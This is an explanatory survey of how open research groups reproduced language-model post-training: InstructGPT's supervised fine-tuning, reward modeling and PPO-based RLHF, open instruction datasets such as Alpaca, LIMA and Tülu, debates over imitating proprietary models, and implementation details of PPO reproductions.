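# Open post-training of language models: how public groups reproduced instruction tuning and RLHF, and how their progress is measured

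## What post-training is and what the first industry reports disclosed

A language model takes text, split into short pieces called tokens, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. It produces a whole answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers first train the model on huge collections of web pages, books and code to produce a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Post-training is all the training after that point, and it shapes how the model answers and what tasks it can do. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build several open models, sorts the methods into three groups: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In his talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language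 Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert said that the word "post-training" came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and became prominent with GPT-4 in 2023.

OpenAI and a few other companies described the early methods in 2022 but withheld most of what an outsider would need to repeat the work. University groups, nonprofit institutes and volunteer communities have since rebuilt the process part by part, most of them starting from OpenAI's report on its InstructGPT model.

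### A base model and a plain instruction

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI's paying customers worked with GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's unhelpful answers partly to its training goal, which was to predict the next word of Internet text rather than to safely do what a user wants. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It replied with four more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, much as a web page listing essay topics might continue. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the words were on a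 random web page.

GPT-3 often failed at tasks it was capable of doing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a test in which GPT-3 was asked the purpose of a list in a short program. In the printed example, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one, though it answered the question about half the time. Putting a few worked examples before the request, a technique known as few-shot prompting, made a useful answer more likely. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for the best prompt of this kind, which helped, but less than training did.

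Later base models behave similarly. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

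### The three stages of InstructGPT

InstructGPT's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, reward model training, and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the development of recipes from this sequence to those of 2026, which often merge many specialist models into one.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to supply the human labor. The contractors had to write many of the first prompts themselves, because customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3. After OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its test page, customers' requests to it became the main source of prompts.

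| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A model answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, also called instruction tuning, keeps the training goal of the base model and changes the text. The model practices predicting the labelers' answers, token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the loss is

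$$\text{SFT loss} = -\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \cdots + \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})\Big]$$

where each $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token after the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Training makes the total over all demonstrations as small as possible. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The sum usually runs over the answer alone, so that, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of his course, the model learns how to respond and not how to ask.

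The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained for 16 passes because human ratings of the answers kept rising.

**The reward model** turns human judgments into a number. Writing a good answer takes a labeler longer than comparing answers that already exist, and a ranking of 4 to 9 answers contains between 6 and 36 pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt with a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) answer. To get from pairs to scores, OpenAI used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for contests between two items. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i$, and the chance that it beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

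$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma$ of the gap, averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point, and 1.31 if it ranks the pair wrongly by one point.

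Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it at the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. For years, its use with language models was justified by practice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) wrote in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it was still unclear why a model of matches between players should work when labelers compare so few of the possible answers, and they provided a theoretical basis for it.

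The labels also set a limit, because two labelers agreed on a comparison only 72.6% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. They therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would, and generalized fairly well to labelers outside their training data.

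**Reinforcement learning** then trains the SFT model to earn high scores. The model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure, with a reward learned from people's preferences, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is

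$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the probabilities of the model $\pi$ move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, here the SFT model. It is a weight $\beta$ times the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

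OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. Suppose that an answer has 100 tokens and that training has made each of them twice as probable. The penalty is then $0.02 \times 100 \times \log 2$, or about 1.4 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers would prefer an answer that scores 1.4 points higher about 80% of the time, so the penalty matters even at this small weight.

RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a decline that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI therefore added a term to the reinforcement learning objective for ordinary pretraining text, with a weight of 27.8. This reversed much of the decline, though the models still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

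### What the training achieved

The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, so 50% means a draw. The judges were the labelers, and the prompts came from customers whose requests were not used in training. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt. In tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

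Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the preference for InstructGPT depended on using judges who had also supplied training data, or on prompts suited to a model built for instructions. New labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Both checks were limited to OpenAI's own customers and hired labelers, and the researchers acknowledged that the model learned the preferences of this particular group. Some of its habits probably came from the instructions to labelers. For example, the team suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions because labelers were told to reward modesty about what one knows.

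All this took little computing power. PPO training of the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A group that already had a base model could therefore hope to have enough computing power for the rest. At the largest companies, the balance has since reversed. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%.

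### What OpenAI kept, and what counts as reproducing it

The paper gives the loss functions, the sizes of the datasets and many settings, down to learning rates and batch sizes. OpenAI's public repository for it adds a model card (a short account of the model's intended use and limits), samples of the models' output on public tests, and the instructions to labelers. OpenAI withheld the following:

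- the weights of the GPT-3 base models, and those of InstructGPT
- the prompts, both the customers' and the labelers'
- the labels, meaning the written demonstrations and the rankings
- the training code

The paper describes a dilemma over whether to release model weights. Once a model is open, its makers can hardly limit harmful uses, but if a few organizations keep such models to themselves, most people have no access to the technology. OpenAI took a middle way by selling access through its own servers. This allowed it to watch for misuse, but the paper concedes that it reduced transparency.

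Outsiders soon found gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed. CarperAI (2022), an open research group, kept a public list of questions about InstructGPT, and one of the first was why the weight on pretraining text was 27.8. The public instruction data of the time was not an adequate substitute for OpenAI's. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Such collections consist largely of classification and question answering because these tasks are easy to grade, but they made up only about 18% of customer requests, while brainstorming and free writing made up 57%. Anthropic, a rival company that reported on similar training in the same year, did release preference data.

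In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that the InstructGPT models its customers used came from a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later described the method for several of these models as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had given the top score of 7. These models were therefore trained without reinforcement learning, although many people took them for the first products of RLHF.

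A model can be open-weight or fully open, and InstructGPT was neither. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1, even if its makers keep everything else private. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and settings. Researchers can run a model, post-train it further and test the result with the weights alone, but they need the data, code and settings to find out whether the training data contained test questions or what a single dataset contributed. Lambert counts the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, among the few fully open runs at large scale. It took about 28 days on 224 GPUs.

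Open groups have used "reproduction" for three different achievements. A group may run the same algorithm with its own code and data on another base model. It may instead use any training method that produces a model that follows instructions about as well as the original. OpenAI's own customers had models like this, which behaved like the InstructGPT described in the paper but had not been trained with PPO. A group may also match the published scores, which requires running the same test under the same conditions.

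Tests score answers in two main ways. When a question has one right answer, a program checks the model's answer against it and reports accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. For open-ended requests, a judge, usually another language model, compares two models' answers, and the test reports a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins. A win rate depends on the prompts, the judge and the opposing model. For InstructGPT, the prompts were private requests, the judges were labelers hired by OpenAI, and the opponents were models that only OpenAI had. Outside groups could try to run InstructGPT's algorithm or match its behavior, but they could not repeat the test behind its best-known result.

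## Open instruction data and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning was the easiest stage of InstructGPT to reproduce because it needs no reward model. Outsiders lacked only the prompts and written answers, which OpenAI had not released. Open groups instead used old research datasets, text generated by language models, chats that users had posted online and contributions from volunteers. They also began to test whether models learned anything from this data beyond how to sound like an assistant.

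### Instructions from existing datasets

Researchers in natural language processing had already built hundreds of labeled datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google rewrote 62 of these datasets as instructions. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, so that a movie review labeled "positive" became a question about the reviewer's opinion. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a movie review. The team then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

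To see whether FLAN could follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks, the team sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type and tested each model on a cluster left out of its training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Scores on new tasks rose as the team added training clusters, and they were much lower when the training data had no instructions. However, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. It also did little for tasks already written as unfinished sentences.

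For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) invited the public to write prompts. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions took part, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The resulting model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Training on more prompts per dataset also made its scores less sensitive to how the prompts were worded.

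Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks in 55 languages from 88 contributors for *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Each task has a written definition, usually with examples of right and wrong answers and explanations of each. Their 11-billion-parameter model scored 9.9 ROUGE-L points higher than the largest InstructGPT on 119 unseen English tasks. ROUGE-L measures how much text an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

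That lead is weak evidence of performance on ordinary requests, because most of the test tasks come from research datasets and call for short answers in a set form. OpenAI's labelers had clearly preferred InstructGPT to models tuned on FLAN and T0 data when judging responses to customers' prompts.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used a base model, GPT-3, to write both the instructions and the answers. The method has six steps:

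1. The researchers and their lab colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example.
2. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and listed them under the words "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continued the list.
3. GPT-3 labeled each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small set of possible answers) or as something else.
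4. GPT-3 wrote an input and then an answer. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to match, because in the usual order it favored one label. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually produced correct sentences.
5. The program dropped instructions with a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.7 or more to an existing one, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and examples that repeated or contradicted each other. The remaining tasks joined the pool, and the cycle began again.
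6. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the finished dataset for two passes.

The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600, and the fine-tuning cost $338. In a sample of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Fine-tuning on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's score on the 119 English test tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9. Text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the right format even from a faulty example.

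The team also wrote 252 instructions closer to everyday use and did their own grading of the answers. Their model gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001. The gains from more data almost stopped after 16,000 instructions. Replacing GPT-3's answers in the training data with those of text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, added 10 points. This last variant was distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, called the teacher.

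In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) applied this variant to LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had just released to researchers. The Stanford group started from the same 175 seed tasks and used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers. According to notes published with the code, its shortcuts included requesting 20 instructions at a time, treating classification like any other task and keeping one example per instruction. The group generated 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

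In a blind comparison by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 comparisons against text-davinci-003 and lost 89. The group called the evaluation preliminary and reported that Alpaca seemed more prone than text-davinci-003 to inventing facts. For instance, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. Alpaca's low price nevertheless attracted attention. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw it as a threat to companies like OpenAI.

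### Shared chats, volunteers and aligned models

Alpaca was trained on instructions generated by a model. Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA from the same month, was trained on real users' requests, taken from ChatGPT conversations they had posted on the website ShareGPT. Its developers announced that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. They did not release their exact dataset, so *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison et al., 2023) used a reconstruction with 168,864 examples. Researchers later collected WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

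Other projects also relied on people to write the answers. Volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote the roughly 15,000 examples in Dolly. The datasets differ in size and also in answer length, which averages 213 tokens in OpenAssistant and 91 in Dolly.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extracted prompts from a model that had already been post-trained. Such a model takes input in a fixed format: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the first marker, and the model continued the text by writing a plausible user request. They then gave it that request as a normal prompt and recorded its answer.

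Repeating this process produced 4 million instructions with answers, without seed tasks or human writers. The two main datasets took 206 and 614 GPU-hours. Llama-3-Instruct could write requests even though fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on answers. The team guesses that models still memorize something of what the requests look like.

To test the data, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on it. The resulting model beat Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers, although Meta had used more than 10 million examples and further training on preferences. Xu and colleagues caution that reasoning performance may suffer.

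### A thousand chosen examples

If the benefit of Self-Instruct data levels off at 16,000 instructions, careful selection might reduce the number needed much further. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. The team, mostly at Meta, took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

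Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was preferred or tied in 58% of comparisons with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than an Alpaca model of the same size trained on 52 times as much data.

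In further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. The varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold made no difference. However, adding 30 sample conversations, a new kind of example, to the 1,000 existing ones raised the share of excellent replies in LIMA's live dialogues from 45% to 76%.

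Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style to use with people. The experiments fit this view but are a weak test of it. The judges rated how good an answer seemed, and style directly affects such ratings. The team did not measure whether more or different data would have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before. The researchers also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that examples of this quality take great effort to write.

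### Copying style and copying ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) compared impressions of models trained on ChatGPT's answers with the models' benchmark results. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Their main, broad dataset combined ShareGPT conversations, answers from a public comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. A second, narrow dataset held about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

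About 70 crowd workers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They rated some 70% of the best broad imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the same kind of training lowered the scores:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

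The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model with the most training data also used one 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT and 13% for an untuned LLaMA. In one example about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model's answer has the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's, but its content is completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as theirs.

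A larger base model improved benchmark scores a lot, while more broad imitation data improved them little or not at all, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open groups to build better base models. The paper's title is harsher than its findings. They wrote that imitation might match ChatGPT broadly if someone collected an enormous and far more varied dataset, and training on their own narrow dataset closed more than half of the larger LLaMA's gap with ChatGPT on Natural Questions. They also noted that a group with a strong base model could use imitation to avoid paying for human demonstrations.

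### Twelve datasets compared

The "Camels" study, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, introduced the first Tülu model. Wang and colleagues put 12 datasets into one chat format and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each. They computed the loss only on the assistant's tokens, in every turn of a conversation.

The table gives results for nine of the datasets and for the mixture used to train Tülu. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GSM has grade-school math problems, and Codex-Eval has programming tasks. AlpacaEval is the win rate against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4. The average also includes a second reasoning test and a multilingual one.

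| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Tokens per answer | MMLU | GSM | Codex-Eval | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 96,913 | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| FLAN V2 | 100,000 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| Human step-by-step solutions | 100,000 | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
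| Dolly | 15,011 | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 34,795 | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | 29 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 answers | 52,002 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Tülu mixture of seven datasets | – | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

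No dataset was best at everything. Among the single datasets, step-by-step solutions helped most with math, FLAN V2 helped most with MMLU, and ShareGPT helped most with open-ended requests. The mixture had the highest average, though it came first on only two of the six tests. The two Alpaca rows show the effect of the teacher model. When GPT-4 wrote the answers instead of text-davinci-003, the win rate nearly tripled and the code score rose by almost 7 points.

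Part of that jump in win rate may come from using GPT-4 itself as the judge. Across the models, win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. GPT-4 also gave a 7-billion-parameter Tülu a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, although expert raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

The base model mattered at least as much as the data, a point on which the Tülu and Berkeley teams agreed. After fine-tuning on the Tülu mixture, four base models of about 7 billion parameters had average scores of 22.2 (OPT), 26.2 (Pythia), 38.3 (LLaMA) and 45.7 (LLaMA-2). The largest Tülu model scored 56.7, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4.

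The Tülu and Berkeley teams disagreed about imitation. In the Tülu experiments, training on ShareGPT data raised LLaMA 13B's scores by 7 points on MMLU and 5.5 on code, but the Berkeley team found no gain on either kind of test from a similar mixture. The prompts may explain part of the difference on MMLU. The Berkeley team put five worked examples before each question, which already show a base model what to do, while the Tülu team gave none. The Tülu team concluded that imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers a wide range of skills.

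Later practice has supported that conclusion. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, published in January 2025, Lambert called distillation from strong models a fundamental part of successful post-training. Ivison's *Language Model Post-Training*, a set of slides for a University of Washington course in spring 2026, describes the usual SFT data as large mixes of chats with added material for particular skills. His example is Tülu 3, a 2024 successor to the model he had helped build. Such mixes apply the narrow imitation that had worked at Berkeley to many skills at once. Developers have since also distilled long written-out reasoning, most prominently from DeepSeek-R1.

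The results of large-scale distillation therefore contradict the advice against imitation more than the experiment behind it. Base models, teachers and datasets have all improved, and the Berkeley team had named better base models and much larger, more varied data as the ways to close the gap. Ivison still warns that simply adding more data will not help. The Berkeley team's finding that raters reward a confident style still holds, and it applies to Magpie's win on AlpacaEval 2 as much as to Vicuna's 90%.

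### The dispute over terms of use

Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for barring commercial use of Alpaca: LLaMA's license was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models to develop competing ones, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. They still released the 52,000 training examples for research.

It was less clear whether OpenAI's terms also covered people who never used its service. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that anyone could collect ShareGPT conversations without using OpenAI's interface. A contract ordinarily binds those who accept it, and the people who downloaded the conversations were often not the users who had accepted OpenAI's terms. Gudibande and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether the open-source community should keep advancing by "stealing" what companies had built, and what legal countermeasures those companies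 could take.

Human-written data avoided the problem, and Databricks advertised the model it trained on Dolly as the first truly open instruction-tuned model. In the Tülu comparison, however, training on the mixture of human-written datasets gave an average score of 39.2, and adding three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models raised it to 45.2. Magpie avoids commercial services by using an open-weight teacher, though licenses for open weights can also impose restrictions, as LLaMA's did on Alpaca.

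By the start of 2025, the worry that such research violated OpenAI's terms had faded among researchers. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this stress had "dropped further" and that training on the outputs of commercial models was common practice. Ivison's 2026 slides describe it as a standard technique. Researchers start with good prompts, often written by people, ask a strong model for modified versions, and have the same or another strong model answer them. This easily yields ten times as much data.

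Distillation from a closed model has another drawback for reproduction, even when the model's terms of use permit it. A group can publish every example it trained on, but it cannot explain how the teacher model generated them. Gudibande and colleagues warned that some scientific questions are hard to answer when a proprietary model is part of the training process.

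## Reproducing RLHF with PPO

Open groups found the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT much harder to reproduce than supervised fine-tuning. PPO keeps several large models running at once, and a run can fail while the reward is still rising. By 2024, public groups had reproduced one of OpenAI's RLHF experiments and worked out which settings keep training stable. Some researchers had begun to argue that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for language models.

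### One PPO step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train on each batch of experience several times without letting the model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, change so much that it collapsed. With a language model, one step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
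2. The reward model reads each finished answer and gives it a single score.
3. The reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, computes how probable it finds each token of the answer. Every token $y_t$ then receives a KL penalty as its reward, $R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$, where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The last token also receives the reward model's score.
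4. A value model predicts, before each token, the total reward still to come. The program uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage, meaning how much better the answer turned out than expected once the policy had chosen that token.
5. The program adjusts the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. It also trains the value model to predict the actual totals more closely.

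For step 4, let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction before token $t$. The difference $\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$ measures how much the outlook improved with that token. If the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and the token's penalty is 0.1, then $\delta_t$ is 0.5. The advantage adds up this difference and the later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

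With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the reward the answer later received minus the prediction. This estimate is accurate on average but noisy. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is steadier but depends entirely on the value model, including its errors. A common setting is $\lambda = 0.95$.

The update in step 5 maximizes the average over all tokens of

$$\min\Big(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

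where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Suppose that a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12, so the policy gains nothing by going further on this batch. If the advantage is negative, the limit is 0.08.

Taking the minimum lets PPO correct a change that has gone the wrong way. If a bad token's probability has risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum selects it and the update still pushes the probability back down. The clip only limits how far the policy moves on one batch, so a KL penalty is used to limit its drift from the SFT model over the whole run.

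On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any clip or penalty. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result.

RLHF with PPO needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. At two bytes per weight, four models of 7 billion parameters fill 56 gigabytes, most of an 80-gigabyte GPU. The policy and the value model also need memory for gradients and optimizer state, because both are being trained. If these two models share weights, as Schulman and colleagues allowed, only three models are needed.

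### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization study

Outsiders could not repeat InstructGPT's test, but OpenAI had published the data for an earlier RLHF experiment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts that included the poster's own summary, marked "TL;DR". They collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them and then ran PPO on models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

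Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the original authors' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this experiment and released their code, models and training logs. They chose summaries because short texts are quick to generate and easier to judge than answers to general instructions. The team, led from the AI company Hugging Face, used Pythia base models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the same learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage. They ran every model size with four random seeds.

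The paper lists 25 implementation details, many of them recovered from OpenAI's code. Several concern the special token that marks the end of a text. Programmers often use the same token to pad short examples to a common length. Because the training code ignores padding, it then ignores the end token too, and the model never learns to stop. The team therefore used two different tokens. The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end token, because its training loss applies only there. In one example, the reward model gave 0.65 at the end token and values as low as −7.04 at earlier ones. A summary without an end token therefore has no valid score, so the team gave it a fixed score of −1, which also taught the policy to finish within the limit of 53 tokens.

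Following OpenAI's method, Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and started the value model from the reward model's weights, since both evaluate text. They kept the value model separate from the policy because Stiennon and colleagues had found that a shared network could damage the policy early in training. Huang and colleagues also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time, which makes both the KL penalty and the ratio $\rho_t$ unreliable.

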